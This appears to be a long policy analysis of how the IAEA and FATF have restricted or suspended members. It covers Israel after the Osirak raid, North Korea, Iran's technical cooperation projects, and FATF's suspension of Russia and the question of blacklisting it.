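In October 1983 Iran proposed rejecting Israel's credentials again. Kennedy, for the United States, said that if the proposal passed, his delegation would leave and the United States would stop participating in the IAEA. Norway, speaking for the Nordic countries, moved that the Conference take no action on the proposal, and the motion passed by 52 votes to 24. Egypt and Nigeria voted with Norway, on what they called procedural grounds. Al-Zahawi admitted that only the American threat kept Iraq from calling for Israel's expulsion, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1984).

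Despite the threat, the Conference decided on lesser penalties at the same meeting. According to a resolution published by the IAEA, it would withhold research contracts from Israel, stop buying Israeli equipment and materials, and hold no scientific meetings in the country. The penalties were conditional, according to Blix's report to the IAEA Conference the next year, and in 1985 Iraq was still asking members to carry them out.

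Al-Zahawi said these measures had "nothing to do with suspension". The Americans and several Europeans said the measures restricted Israel's rights as a member. The IAEA's own lawyers later gave the second view some support when their 1988 opinion listed the same benefits among those a suspended state could lose. But the lawyers may have had this resolution in mind, so their list is not independent evidence.

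| Vote | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| September 1981 | End assistance to Israel; consider suspension in 1982 | 51 | 8 | 27 | Adopted |
| September 1982 | Suspend Israel | 43 | 27 | 16 | Failed |
| September 1982 | Reject Israel's credentials (after the late vote) | 41 | 40 | 6 | Adopted |
| October 1983 | Take no action on rejecting Israel's credentials | 52 | 24 | 7 | Adopted |
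| October 1983 | Withhold contracts, purchases and meetings | 49 | 24 | 17 | Adopted |

The two proposals to cut Israel's benefits attracted more support than the two that challenged its membership or its seat. Brazil and Argentina, for example, voted against rejecting Israel's credentials in 1982 but voted for the sanctions in 1983.

In 1984 the Conference asked Blix to obtain Israel's undertaking not to attack such plants again. Blix consulted for a year and called the results inconclusive. On the first day of the 1985 Conference, Israel's representative in Vienna sent him a letter, and three days later an Israeli delegate made a fuller statement on his government's behalf. Israel promised not to attack or threaten "any nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes", in Iraq or anywhere else.

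Iraq and 14 other states wanted to enforce the 1983 sanctions anyway. The Nordic countries wanted to accept the assurance and close the subject. The United States was the IAEA's largest contributor, and its delegate, Boggs, again hinted at withdrawal, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1986). Syria's delegate, Haddad, answered that states were free to walk out and that the others could manage without them. The sanctions motion failed to get two-thirds of the votes, and the Los Angeles Times reported that this had averted an American walkout.

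The Conference then adopted the IAEA's *Consequences of the Israeli Military Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Reactor*, which followed the Nordic approach. Members noted in it that Israel had committed not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities. They imposed no sanctions but agreed that the IAEA would examine the matter if such attacks happened again.

The American threat was only one reason for this outcome. The European Community had objected since 1981 to restricting a member's rights, and it opposed Iraq's draft partly because Israel had improved its offer. But Iraq had dropped its demand for expulsion because of the threat.

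The pressure on Israel had some effect. In 1981 its prime minister, Menachem Begin, threatened to bomb the reactor again if Iraq repaired it, but by 1985 Israel had made a public promise that named Iraq. Haddad, who read the promise carefully, thought it worthless. Israel accepted that IAEA safeguards provided "evidence" that a plant was peaceful but did not call that evidence decisive, so it could still judge for itself.

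### North Korea leaves the IAEA

Article XII.C applied more straightforwardly to North Korea, because inspectors had found a breach of safeguards. The country had joined the IAEA in 1974 and the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. Inspectors soon concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium, which can be used in bombs, than it had declared. It refused to let them into two sites where they could have settled the question. On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council.

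The Board left North Korea's assistance in place for another 14 months. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. On 10 June the Board used Article XII.C to suspend all the IAEA's non-medical assistance to the country. Three days later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the IAEA, and it has not rejoined.

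North Korea's withdrawal from the IAEA ended its membership but not its safeguards agreement, which was to last for as long as it belonged to the NPT. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, then suspended the announcement a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. It claimed that this gave it a special status that let it limit inspections. The IAEA rejected the claim and held that the whole agreement still applied.

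In practice, access depended on a political bargain. Former US President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang within days of the withdrawal, and North Korea agreed to let the inspectors at Yongbyon stay. That October it promised the United States that it would freeze its main plutonium plants in return for two modern power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002, a month before it announced its final withdrawal from the NPT. During those eight years the IAEA could confirm that the frozen plants were idle, but it never got the access it needed to work out how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

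The assistance decision did not cause the whole crisis. North Korea was already resisting inspections, and the United States was preparing to ask the Security Council for sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. But the timing strongly suggests that the Board's resolution triggered North Korea's departure. The Board had given up its last connection with North Korea as a member to impose a penalty too small to change North Korea's mind. The inspectors stayed only because the Americans had something much larger to offer.

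### Sorting Iran's projects

In November 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with the safety of a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. Such a reactor is well suited to making plutonium, and the IAEA's Board had found Iran in non-compliance the year before. Western governors did not want the IAEA to help finish the reactor, while developing countries worried about political conditions on assistance. The Board set the Arak request aside and approved Iran's seven other projects.

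A month later the Security Council settled most of this argument for the Board. Resolution 1737, adopted on 23 December 2006, imposed binding limits on the IAEA's technical cooperation with Iran. The secretariat could apply them to each project by asking a few questions in order.

1. Does the project relate to enrichment, reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from used fuel) or heavy water? If so, the IAEA must stop it.
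2. If not, does it serve food, agriculture, medicine, safety or another humanitarian purpose? If so, it may continue.
3. If not, is it necessary for a light-water reactor, the ordinary kind of power reactor, or for its fuel? If so, it may continue, and otherwise it must stop.

The order of the tests matters. Help with safety at Arak would pass the second test, but it fails the first because the reactor uses heavy water. Help with safety at Bushehr, the light-water power station Russia was building for Iran, could go ahead.

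Iran was taking part in 55 IAEA projects, some of its own and some shared with other countries. The secretariat reviewed them and reported in February 2007 that 22 would have to stop, wholly or in part. The Board approved the cuts by consensus on 8 March. Governments that had disagreed bitterly over Israel's assistance could accept them because the Security Council had directly instructed the IAEA. In resolution 487, by contrast, the Council had condemned Israel without ordering sanctions, as Davis pointed out in 1982.

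Iran stayed in the IAEA but reduced what inspectors could see. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol, a set of wider inspection rights, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. In January 2007, after resolution 1737, it barred 38 inspectors. In March, after the Council added more sanctions, Iran said it would no longer give the IAEA early design information about new plants. Ordinary inspections of its declared nuclear material continued. The sanctions and the referral to the Council seem to have provoked these steps much more than the loss of projects did.

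The Council's limits on assistance ended in January 2016, when Iran's nuclear agreement with six major powers took effect.

### After the finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, for failing over several years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The Board did not cut off assistance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three of its main nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors left the country in early July.

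Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the nuclear agreement to restore earlier UN Security Council sanctions on Iran from 28 September 2025, including the limits on assistance in resolution 1737. The restored limits have no expiry date, and only a new Council resolution can lift them. Russia and China say that the restoration was invalid, so a dispute over a single Iranian project could become an argument about whether resolution 1737 applies.

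The IAEA and Iran had agreed in Cairo that September on steps towards resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to some undamaged plants but not to the bombed enrichment sites. In November the Board demanded full information about those sites and Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement void. By then the Board had little to gain from cutting assistance further, because the Council had already restricted the most important projects and Iran was withholding access for reasons unrelated to technical assistance.

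The attacks also revived the question members had put aside in 1985. The Natanz enrichment plant was under safeguards when Israel bombed it. Israel regarded Iran's programme as a path to a weapon, so it could say it had kept its promise about "peaceful" plants, much as Haddad had feared. At the General Conference in September 2025, Iran proposed a resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities, then withdrew it before the vote. Western diplomats said the United States had raised the possibility of cutting its funding if the resolution passed and members moved to restrict Israel's rights.

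### When a cut-off is worth its cost

Withholding assistance gives the IAEA the least leverage over the states its members worry about most, because a government that can build an enrichment plant can usually do without the agency's help. The poor countries that would miss that help are much less likely to have a secret weapons programme. The exemptions for medicine and food reduce the leverage further, but they are still right because patients and farmers should not suffer for a government's violations.

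Members therefore gain little from cutting off assistance beyond formally expressing disapproval, and they must weigh that against the state's likely response. Safeguards agreements would remain in force if the state left the IAEA, but inspectors can work only with the government's daily cooperation. Before voting, it would help members to know which inspections the state could obstruct immediately, and whether anyone could offer it something to let the inspectors stay.

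A large contributor's threat to leave is easier to judge than it first appears. The United States voted against the cut in Israel's assistance in 1981 but kept taking part. It left in 1982, when members excluded Israel's delegation, and stayed after the sanctions vote of 1983. It was evidently willing to accept Israel's loss of benefits but not its exclusion from meetings. The United States had also warned members in 1981 and twice on the day of the credentials vote, so the 41 governments that voted against Israel either did not believe the warnings or thought the gesture worth the risk.

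Many governments have argued that punishing a state endangers inspection. In 1981, Peru's delegate said that suspending Israel would leave no means of getting its plants under safeguards, and Argentina's said that suspension would weaken other countries' influence. Sigvard Eklund had given a similar warning about South Africa. North Korea is the best evidence for this view, although inspections there were failing before the Board withheld assistance. The argument is weaker where there is little inspection to lose. Israel had never opened all its plants to inspectors, and the danger to safeguards in 1982 came from the unpaid dues of its ally, the United States.

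Syria's delegate argued in 1981 that disregarding the raid on Osirak would encourage further acts of war. Cuba's delegate said in 1985 that without effective measures the IAEA would in effect concede a right to attack. They were right that members come to expect no response from a body that never responds. But a cut of 145,000 dollars would not deter a state from launching an air strike. Anyone who believes that inaction rewards violations needs to argue for a stronger penalty, and stronger penalties are the most likely to make the IAEA lose its inspectors or its money.

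The case for withholding assistance is much stronger when the assistance would advance the work that members want to stop. The IAEA could refuse to help with the Arak reactor without predicting whether Iran would give in, because refusing kept the agency from contributing to the reactor either way.

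## Suspending membership while duties continue: FATF and Russia

FATF gives members little assistance that it could withhold, but it can exclude them from the meetings that write the rules. It suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but told it to keep applying the standards and paying its dues. FATF had never suspended a member before, according to *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation's Membership* (2023), a client note by the law firm Debevoise. It had come close to suspending Austria in 2000 and Turkey in 2013, but both changed their laws before the deadline.

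### Threats to Austria and Turkey

Austrian banks used to offer anonymous savings books. Anyone who had the book and knew its password could withdraw the money, so banks did not know who their customers were, although identifying customers is one of FATF's most basic requirements. FATF's President wrote to the Austrian government and in September 1998 sent a mission to Vienna. The finance minister, Rudolf Edlinger, agreed to stop banks from opening new anonymous accounts but would not deal with the existing ones, according to the legal database i-law. In February 1999 FATF publicly warned financial institutions about the accounts.

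A year later FATF announced that it would suspend Austria on 15 June 2000 unless the government publicly promised to eliminate anonymous savings books by the end of June 2002 and put a bill to that effect before parliament. In the same month as the announcement, 14 EU governments cut back their contacts with Austria because the far-right Freedom Party had joined its government, but FATF's conditions concerned only the savings books. Austria amended its Banking Act in time and was never suspended.

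Turkey resisted for longer. Its mutual evaluation, adopted in February 2007, found that it had not properly made terrorist financing a crime and had no adequate legal means of freezing terrorists' assets. In May 2012 FATF's President led a delegation to Turkey to press ministers and members of parliament. The next month FATF (2012) gave Turkey until October to pass a law and said it would otherwise open discussions on Turkey's membership.

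Turkey had not passed a law by October 2012, so FATF decided to suspend it on 22 February 2013 unless it corrected the terrorist-financing offence and created a legal framework for freezing assets, according to FATF (2012). Turkey's parliament passed a law on 7 February, and it was signed on 15 February, a week before the deadline. FATF (2013) judged that the law fixed many of the shortcomings but not all of them, called off the suspension, and accepted Turkey's promise to report on the rest before June.

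Turkey had done nothing about its terrorist-financing rules for more than five years, then passed a law 111 days after FATF set a date. Two cases are limited evidence, and both governments also had to consider how foreign banks would treat them. Still, the threats look well designed, because each government could meet the conditions by passing a law and outsiders could check whether it had. FATF also accepted a Turkish law it considered incomplete, so it evidently cared more about getting the legislation than about imposing the penalty.

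In October 2012 FATF justified its threat to suspend Turkey by calling suspension an appropriate response when a member keeps failing to fix serious deficiencies found in a mutual evaluation. By that standard Russia was an unlikely candidate, because its 2019 evaluation had gone fairly well.

### From a statement to a suspension

FATF's first statement on the invasion, on 4 March 2022, imposed no penalty on Russia. FATF expressed "grave concern" about the invasion's effect on money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes, and announced that it was reviewing Russia's role. A few days later, Vixio's *FATF Stops Short Of Action Over Russian Invasion* (2022) predicted that FATF was unlikely to take any meaningful action soon, because Russia was largely compliant with the standards. That prediction was reasonable given the Austrian and Turkish precedents, but FATF did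 act within four months.

| Date | Step | What Russia lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2022 | Public statement | Nothing; its role was under review |
| 21 April 2022 | Declaration by FATF ministers | Nothing |
| June 2022 | First restrictions | Leadership and advisory roles; any part in decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership; the right to supply assessors and reviewers |
| October 2022 | Further restrictions | Places on project teams; attendance at regional bodies' meetings as a FATF member |
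| 24 February 2023 | Suspension | All FATF meetings and members' documents |

The ministers, meeting in Washington, mostly repeated the March statement, according to *The FATF has confirmed a blatant violation of international standards by Russia*, by the State Financial Monitoring Service of Ukraine. The main change came in June, when FATF took away most of Russia's influence within the organization, while crediting it with helping to build up the anti-money-laundering network in Eurasia since joining in 2003.

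Before the October Plenary, the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions, a group of outside experts, called for FATF to exclude Russia. Its *Statement on Why Russia Should Be Excluded from the Financial Task Force* (2022) accused Russia of "wholesale violation" of FATF's standards and argued that exclusion would warn companies and banks that Russia was no longer a reliable financial centre. FATF took the smaller step of barring Russia from current and future project teams, the small groups that prepare studies and guidance. It also stopped Russia from attending meetings of the regional bodies as a FATF member, according to FATF (2022). Russia could still attend the Eurasian Group (EAG), the regional body it belongs to in its own right.

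By February 2023, Russia could no longer help decide anything important, so the suspension mainly took away its access to information. It could no longer listen to the discussions, read the drafts, or influence other delegations by being in the room. Ukraine's finance minister, Serhiy Marchenko, called the decision "not enough" but a step in the right direction, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

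### Were the reasons technical or political?

In the suspension statement, FATF condemned the war and attacks on public infrastructure, and said Russia's actions went against its core principles of promoting the security, safety and integrity of the global financial system. It also called them a gross violation of the "international cooperation and mutual respect" on which members had agreed to apply the standards. It mentioned the UN General Assembly's demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, reports that Russia was trading arms with countries under UN sanctions, and malicious cyber-activity from Russia.

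The UN resolution is plainly a political ground. FATF was cautious about it, and its statement only "acknowledges" the resolution. China, India and South Africa, all FATF members, had abstained when the General Assembly adopted it in March 2022. FATF works by consensus, so it could hardly have asked them to endorse the resolution a year later.

The arms trade is closest to FATF's field. Recommendation 7 of the FATF standards requires countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN has sanctioned over weapons of mass destruction, notably those of North Korea. A government that buys shells from North Korea breaks the UN arms embargo, and may undermine the financial sanctions too if the money reaches a sanctioned company or bank. But FATF referred only to "reports" of such trade and made no finding of its own.

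The next technical review, a follow-up report that the EAG approved in December 2023, ten months after the suspension, raised Russia's rating on Recommendation 7 from partially to largely compliant. The review covered what FATF's *Russian Federation's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) calls technical compliance, which means whether a country has the required laws and rules. A government can have good rules for its banks and still break the sanctions itself. Still, Russia's ratings do not support FATF's most technical reason for suspending it.

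Cyberattacks are a weaker ground for suspension, because hacking a bank does not in itself breach a FATF standard. FATF reasonably argued in March 2022 that attacks on financial institutions could stop banks and authorities from carrying out basic checks on money laundering.

The decision was therefore mainly political, with some technical grounds. The best evidence is the order of events. FATF based its first restrictions, in June 2022, on the invasion and did not mention arms deals. It is also hard to imagine members suspending Russia over hacking and unconfirmed reports of arms purchases if there had been no war.

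A better technical argument for suspending Russia is that members could hardly discuss sanctions evasion frankly with Russian officials present, though FATF only hinted at this when it spoke of mutual respect. FATF works by peer review. Officials read each other's confidential drafts, visit each other's regulators and discuss which schemes criminals are using. After February 2022, one urgent subject was how Russia might get round financial sanctions, and FATF was warning every jurisdiction to look out for this. The argument doesn't depend on whether Russia's laws meet the standards, and it would apply to any member that most of the others were trying to isolate financially. But it justifies keeping Russia out of only some discussions, and a project on art dealers or casinos would not obviously be one of them.

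### A suspension without a suspension clause

FATF is not based on a treaty, so its members had no legal test like the IAEA's to meet. They relied on a political commitment that Russia made when it joined, and decided for themselves that Russia had broken it.

It is harder to explain how FATF could suspend Russia by consensus, since a member facing suspension should be able to block any decision that every member has to accept. The June 2022 restrictions largely removed this problem for later decisions by barring Russia from taking part in decisions on governance and membership. But FATF's statement does not explain how it adopted those restrictions, which Russia presumably opposed. Members may simply have disregarded Russia's objection. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which also worked by consensus, adopted an express rule allowing this in January 1992 and used it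 to suspend Yugoslavia that July. An express rule is clearly preferable, because the member at least knows beforehand that its objection will not count.

Even without a say in the decision, Russia had some protection because FATF decides by consensus. Any of several governments that had not joined the sanctions could have held up the decision, and China, India and South Africa had obvious reasons to worry about the precedent. They did not block it, though that does not mean they supported it. The need for consensus partly serves the purpose that a legal test serves in other bodies, and it probably explains why FATF moved in stages over a year.

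Russia's main reply is that it has met its obligations as a member. TASS's *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* reported in October 2024 that Russia had repeatedly confirmed its full compliance. Russia's laws do mostly comply. After the follow-up report, Russia was compliant or largely compliant with 37 of the 40 Recommendations and partially compliant with the other three, which cover accounts held by politically powerful people, new technologies and wire transfers. The 2019 evaluation also found that, in practice, Russia needed to do more to investigate complex money laundering, especially when the money went abroad.

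This record doesn't answer FATF's charge, which concerned the invasion, though it would have fully answered a threat like the one Turkey faced. Russia has a fairer complaint about consistency, because FATF's earlier threats gave members no warning that it might suspend one of them for going to war. Yet Russian officials seem to have put more effort into playing down the suspension than into making this complaint. In June 2024 Rosfinmonitoring, the Russian financial intelligence agency, stressed that Russia was still active in the global network, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024). At a parliamentary committee in November 2026, Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of the Bank of Russia, pointed out that FATF had suspended Russia, not expelled it. She used the word "politicised" only for Ukraine's requests to put Russia on a FATF list.

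### What Russia lost and what it still owes

A suspended member is in some ways worse off than a state that never joined. Debevoise explained that Russia cannot read members' documents, attend meetings or contribute to FATF's work, apart from the process that decides whether it has fixed its deficiencies. Ukraine is not a FATF member, but it attended the October 2023 Plenary using part of the quota of MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, according to the State Financial Monitoring Service of Ukraine's *The FATF Plenary confirmed further suspension of Russia’s membership*. Russian officials presumably cannot attend through the EAG in the same way, because they are banned from all FATF meetings.

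Russia remains on FATF's list of members, marked with an asterisk, and must still apply the standards and pay its dues. The IAEA's lawyers separated rights from duties in a similar way in 1988. But a suspended IAEA member would owe its dues under a treaty, whereas Russia's duties to FATF, like its former rights, are not legally binding. Debevoise thought it unclear whether Russia would comply, and FATF could not respond to non-payment by taking away Russia's vote.

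Foreign banks and regulators enforce the duty to apply FATF's standards, because they rely on its evaluations and lists whether or not a country is a member. Leaving FATF would save Russia its dues and gain it little else. Its membership of the EAG would still require it to apply the same standards, and it would give up its claim to return to FATF. North Korea lost only a little assistance when it left the IAEA in 1994, but Russia would risk losing more by abandoning the standards, because it needs foreign banks to keep handling its payments.

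Russia seems to be acting on this. Its rating on new technologies fell from compliant to partially compliant in the follow-up report, which makes crypto-assets an obvious weak spot. The Russian banking magazine Банковское обозрение (2025) reports that Bogdan Shablya of the Bank of Russia called for proper regulation of cryptocurrency at a banking forum in September 2025, citing the coming evaluation and FATF's Recommendation on the subject. The magazine concluded that Russia was working to a 2027 deadline for these rules so that they would be ready when the evaluation began. Russia had its own reasons to regulate crypto, and the magazine was wary of relying on Western companies to decide which tokens were clean. Even so, Russia is preparing its laws for a review against standards that it no longer helps to write because its membership is suspended.

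#### Leading the regional body

FATF decided that Russia would remain an active member of the EAG and keep all its rights there. The EAG has nine members: Russia, Belarus, China, India and five Central Asian states. Yury Chikhanchin, the head of Rosfinmonitoring, chairs the group, and Russia's current term runs through 2026 and 2027.

Chikhanchin chaired the EAG's meeting in Ashgabat in May 2026, where the delegations included FATF's Secretariat and the United States (EAG 2026). The members approved follow-up reports on Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. They also reviewed a plan to help Iran, which is on FATF's blacklist, correct the weaknesses in its system. Russia and Tajikistan had already shared their legislation with Iranian officials.

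There is a good case for this arrangement. Money launderers in Central Asia use Russian banks, and the region's other governments would lose a great deal if Russia stopped taking part. FATF also needs someone to keep checking Russia. But the restrictions of June 2022 were meant to keep Russia out of leadership and advisory roles at FATF, and the EAG gives it a leading role at the regional level.

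According to FATF, in June 2026 it launched a Global Strategy Group in which the chairs of the regional bodies advise it on strategy. As chair of the EAG, Chikhanchin would ordinarily have a place in the group. In its account of the launch, FATF does not say whether he attended the group's meeting that month or whether the suspension keeps him out. If the suspension does not keep him out, Russia has regained through its regional body an advisory role that FATF took away in 2022. FATF had good reason to give regional bodies more influence, since most countries that apply its standards have no seat of their own at FATF, but it should say publicly how this works when a suspended member chairs a regional body.

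### A review at every Plenary

When FATF suspended Russia, it promised to consider at every Plenary whether there were grounds to lift or modify the restrictions. The Plenary has met eleven times since, and Russia's status has not changed.

Some of these reviews clearly took place. Ukraine's monitoring service listed Russia's membership among the matters the Plenary considered in October 2023. In February 2024 FATF issued a new statement warning about ransomware, the financing of weapons programmes, and Russia's growing financial ties with countries subject to FATF countermeasures. In June 2024 Rosfinmonitoring reported that its status was unchanged after the Plenary had gone through the agenda.

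FATF has said less and less about Russia's suspension over time. After the October 2024 Plenary, it confirmed the suspension and warned about attempts to get round the measures against Russia, according to Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended*. By October 2025, it gave the matter one sentence, saying that the suspension "continues to stand" and referring readers to the February 2024 statement (FATF, 2025). It used almost the same sentence in February 2026 (FATF, 2026) and again in June. After the June meeting, ZN.UA's *Russia off FATF’s radar* complained that FATF had again issued no new statement condemning Russia, and blamed Ukraine's own monitoring service for failing to get one.

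Russian state media reported no change after the October 2026 Plenary either. FATF may well be keeping its promise, but nobody outside the meetings can tell whether members seriously discuss the suspension each time or just carry it over. The suspension has no expiry date, so it stays in place if a Plenary takes no action.

FATF's reasons have also shifted. In June 2022 it objected to the invasion, while its new text of February 2024 mentions the war but concentrates on the financial risks that Russia poses. This gives the suspension a firmer basis in FATF's own field but makes the eventual review harder, because a ceasefire in Ukraine would not by itself end Russia's financial ties with North Korea and Iran. FATF has also not said which of its concerns Russia would have to resolve, whereas Austria and Turkey each knew exactly what to do and by when.

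### The evaluation planned for 2028

Russia will probably face a full mutual evaluation while it is still suspended. FATF's *Global Assessment Calendar* gives June 2028 as the possible date of the assessors' visit and February 2029 for the Plenary discussion. Polyakova told the parliamentary committee that the Bank of Russia was preparing for the 2028 evaluation and took it very seriously, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026), because a good result would protect Russia's trade with friendly countries. She hoped to repeat the success of 2019, when by her account Russia finished among the best five.

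Galina Bobrysheva, a deputy head of Rosfinmonitoring, expects the evaluation to start in 2027. The dates are compatible, because a country must submit a lot of written material before the assessors arrive.

It is less clear who will carry out the evaluation. Polyakova spoke of a FATF commission. The calendar lists FATF and the EAG together, as FATF usually does for a country that belongs to both. But Банковское обозрение reported that the EAG would evaluate Russia using FATF's approach, without FATF's global experts.

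The follow-up report suggests the magazine is right. Because of the suspension, FATF left that review to the EAG, which used experts from China, India and Uzbekistan, according to the EAG's *On publication of the follow-up report of the Russian Federation* (2024). The EAG's members approved the report, which then went through FATF's quality and consistency check before both bodies published it. The most likely arrangement for 2028 is the same process on a larger scale. Russia would supply information, receive the assessors and answer their questions like any other country. If the resulting report also went to the FATF Plenary, FATF would have to decide whether to let Russian officials in to defend it. The exception Debevoise described for Russia's own deficiencies suggests it could.

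An evaluation by the EAG has an obvious weakness, because none of the other eight members has joined the Western sanctions and several depend heavily on trade with Russia. Russia also helps train the assessors. The EAG credits a Moscow training centre with helping to prepare more of them for the coming round, and calls the centre a leading donor of technical assistance. Russia's term as chair should end before the 2028 visit, but not before the preparatory work if that begins in 2027.

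The result may still be useful. The experts who raised three of Russia's ratings in 2023 also lowered one, and China and India are FATF members whose own evaluations other governments need to trust. FATF's quality check should catch a rating that is far out of line with how other countries were treated, but it is less likely to reveal questions the assessors left out.

The most awkward subject will be North Korea. Since 2013 FATF evaluations have covered how well a country's measures work in practice as well as its laws, so the assessors will have to judge whether Russia stops money from reaching people and companies under UN sanctions. They will have less official evidence because in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. The evaluation may finally provide a technical assessment of the arms trade between the two countries,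 which FATF could only call "reports" in 2023, although most of the assessors' governments would prefer not to discuss it.

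## Deciding whether a suspended member also belongs on a blacklist

Ukraine has been asking FATF to blacklist Russia since April 2022, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again* (2024). It has not waited for the 2028 evaluation to show whether Russia stops money from reaching North Korea. FATF designed its listing procedure for countries with weak controls against financial crime, and Russia's case does not fit it well.

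### How FATF lists a country

A country can come up for review in three ways, according to FATF:

- It stays out of the regional bodies, or does not let its evaluation results come out on time.
- A FATF member or a regional body nominates it because of a specific risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or the financing of weapons programmes.
- It does badly in its mutual evaluation.

FATF has fixed thresholds for a bad evaluation. Assessors rate a country's laws against 40 Recommendations, and rate how well its system works in practice against 11 "Immediate Outcomes", such as whether it confiscates criminals' money. Any one of these results leads to a review:

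| What assessors rate | Result that leads to a review |
|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 20 or more ratings of non-compliant or partially compliant |
| Six core Recommendations | 3 or more ratings of non-compliant or partially compliant |
| 11 Immediate Outcomes | 9 or more ratings of low or moderate, including at least two lows |
| 11 Immediate Outcomes | 6 or more ratings of low |

The six core Recommendations cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.

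The review then follows these steps.

1. A country with poor evaluation results has a year to correct them before the formal review. FATF does not mention such a year for nominated countries.
2. One of four regional groups of experts analyses the remaining weaknesses. The country can argue its case to them in person before the Plenary meets.
3. If FATF thinks progress is too slow, it draws up an action plan with the country and asks for a high-level political commitment to carry it out.
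4. A country that makes the commitment goes on the grey list. The blacklist is for countries with more serious weaknesses, usually ones that have not cooperated.
5. Experts visit the country when it has finished its plan, and the Plenary decides by consensus whether to remove it, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025).

In October 2024 FATF began giving priority for review to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above 10 billion dollars, while mostly passing over the least developed countries (FATF, 2024). It expected this change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the next round. Russia's financial sector is easily large enough for priority, but size alone does not start a review.

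### The lists after the October 2026 Plenary

FATF left the blacklist unchanged on 30 October 2026 and removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Of the 22 jurisdictions in FATF's June list, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), 18 remained on the grey list.

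| List | Jurisdictions | What FATF asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist, with countermeasures | North Korea, Iran | Cut ties with North Korean banks and limit other business with the country; take measures against Iran such as restricting its banks' branches abroad |
| Blacklist, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Apply extra checks in proportion to the risk, without disrupting aid or money that migrants send home |
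| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take FATF's findings into account when judging risk |

FATF's complaints about Iran, as Finanssivalvonta summarises them, are mostly legal. Iran's terrorist-financing offence is inadequate, it has no proper system for freezing assets under sanctions, and it attached broad reservations to two UN conventions. It has not completed most of its 2016 action plan. FATF pays more attention to conduct with the other two countries, North Korea and Myanmar. It cites North Korea's illicit financing of weapons of mass destruction, and in October it strengthened its call on Myanmar to deal with the scam operations based there. The distinction matters for Russia, whose laws look much better than its conduct.

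### Ukraine's evidence

Most of Ukraine's case concerns Russia's dealings with North Korea and Iran. Ukraine gave FATF a dossier before the October 2024 Plenary, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024). Ukraine's finance ministry said North Korea had supplied Russia with missiles and then troops in return for oil. It also said Russia was buying ballistic missiles from Iran and that Russian and Iranian banks were cooperating closely. The dossier also covered Russia's funding of the Wagner mercenary group, its use of cryptocurrency, and the laundering of money from stolen Ukrainian grain and minerals.

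Ukraine's Ministry of Finance also accused Russia of working with cybercriminals such as Evil Corp. The United States blames that group for Dridex, malware that hit hundreds of banks in more than 40 countries and led to thefts of about $100 million. The ministry added in *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia* that Russia had failed to stop its crypto exchanges from handling money linked to terrorists and criminals.

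The North Korean evidence is the strongest, because UN sanctions bind every state and FATF treats North Korea as one of the gravest threats to the financial system. The cybercrime evidence also fits FATF's work fairly well. Gangs that steal from banks or extort ransoms have to launder the money, and a government that tolerates them is presumably not looking for the laundering. The payments to Wagner fit less clearly, because a state that openly pays for its own mercenaries may have nothing to launder.

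### Are there any "formal grounds"?

Polyakova of the Bank of Russia also told the parliamentary committee in November 2026 that Russia had been nominated 14 times for FATF's lists, according to ПРАЙМ. She said there were "no formal grounds" for listing it. The Plenary has met 14 times since April 2022, so her figure would fit one attempt per meeting. Ukraine cannot nominate a country itself because it is not a FATF member, so if she meant formal nominations, a member or a regional body must have made them on Ukraine's behalf.

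Polyakova is right about the ratings. Russia is only partially compliant with three Recommendations, none of them among the core six, and it would need 17 more ratings that low to reach the main threshold. By FATF's own thresholds, blacklisting Russia was not the "slam dunk" that Timothy Ash, an emerging-markets strategist, told the Kyiv Independent it should have been.

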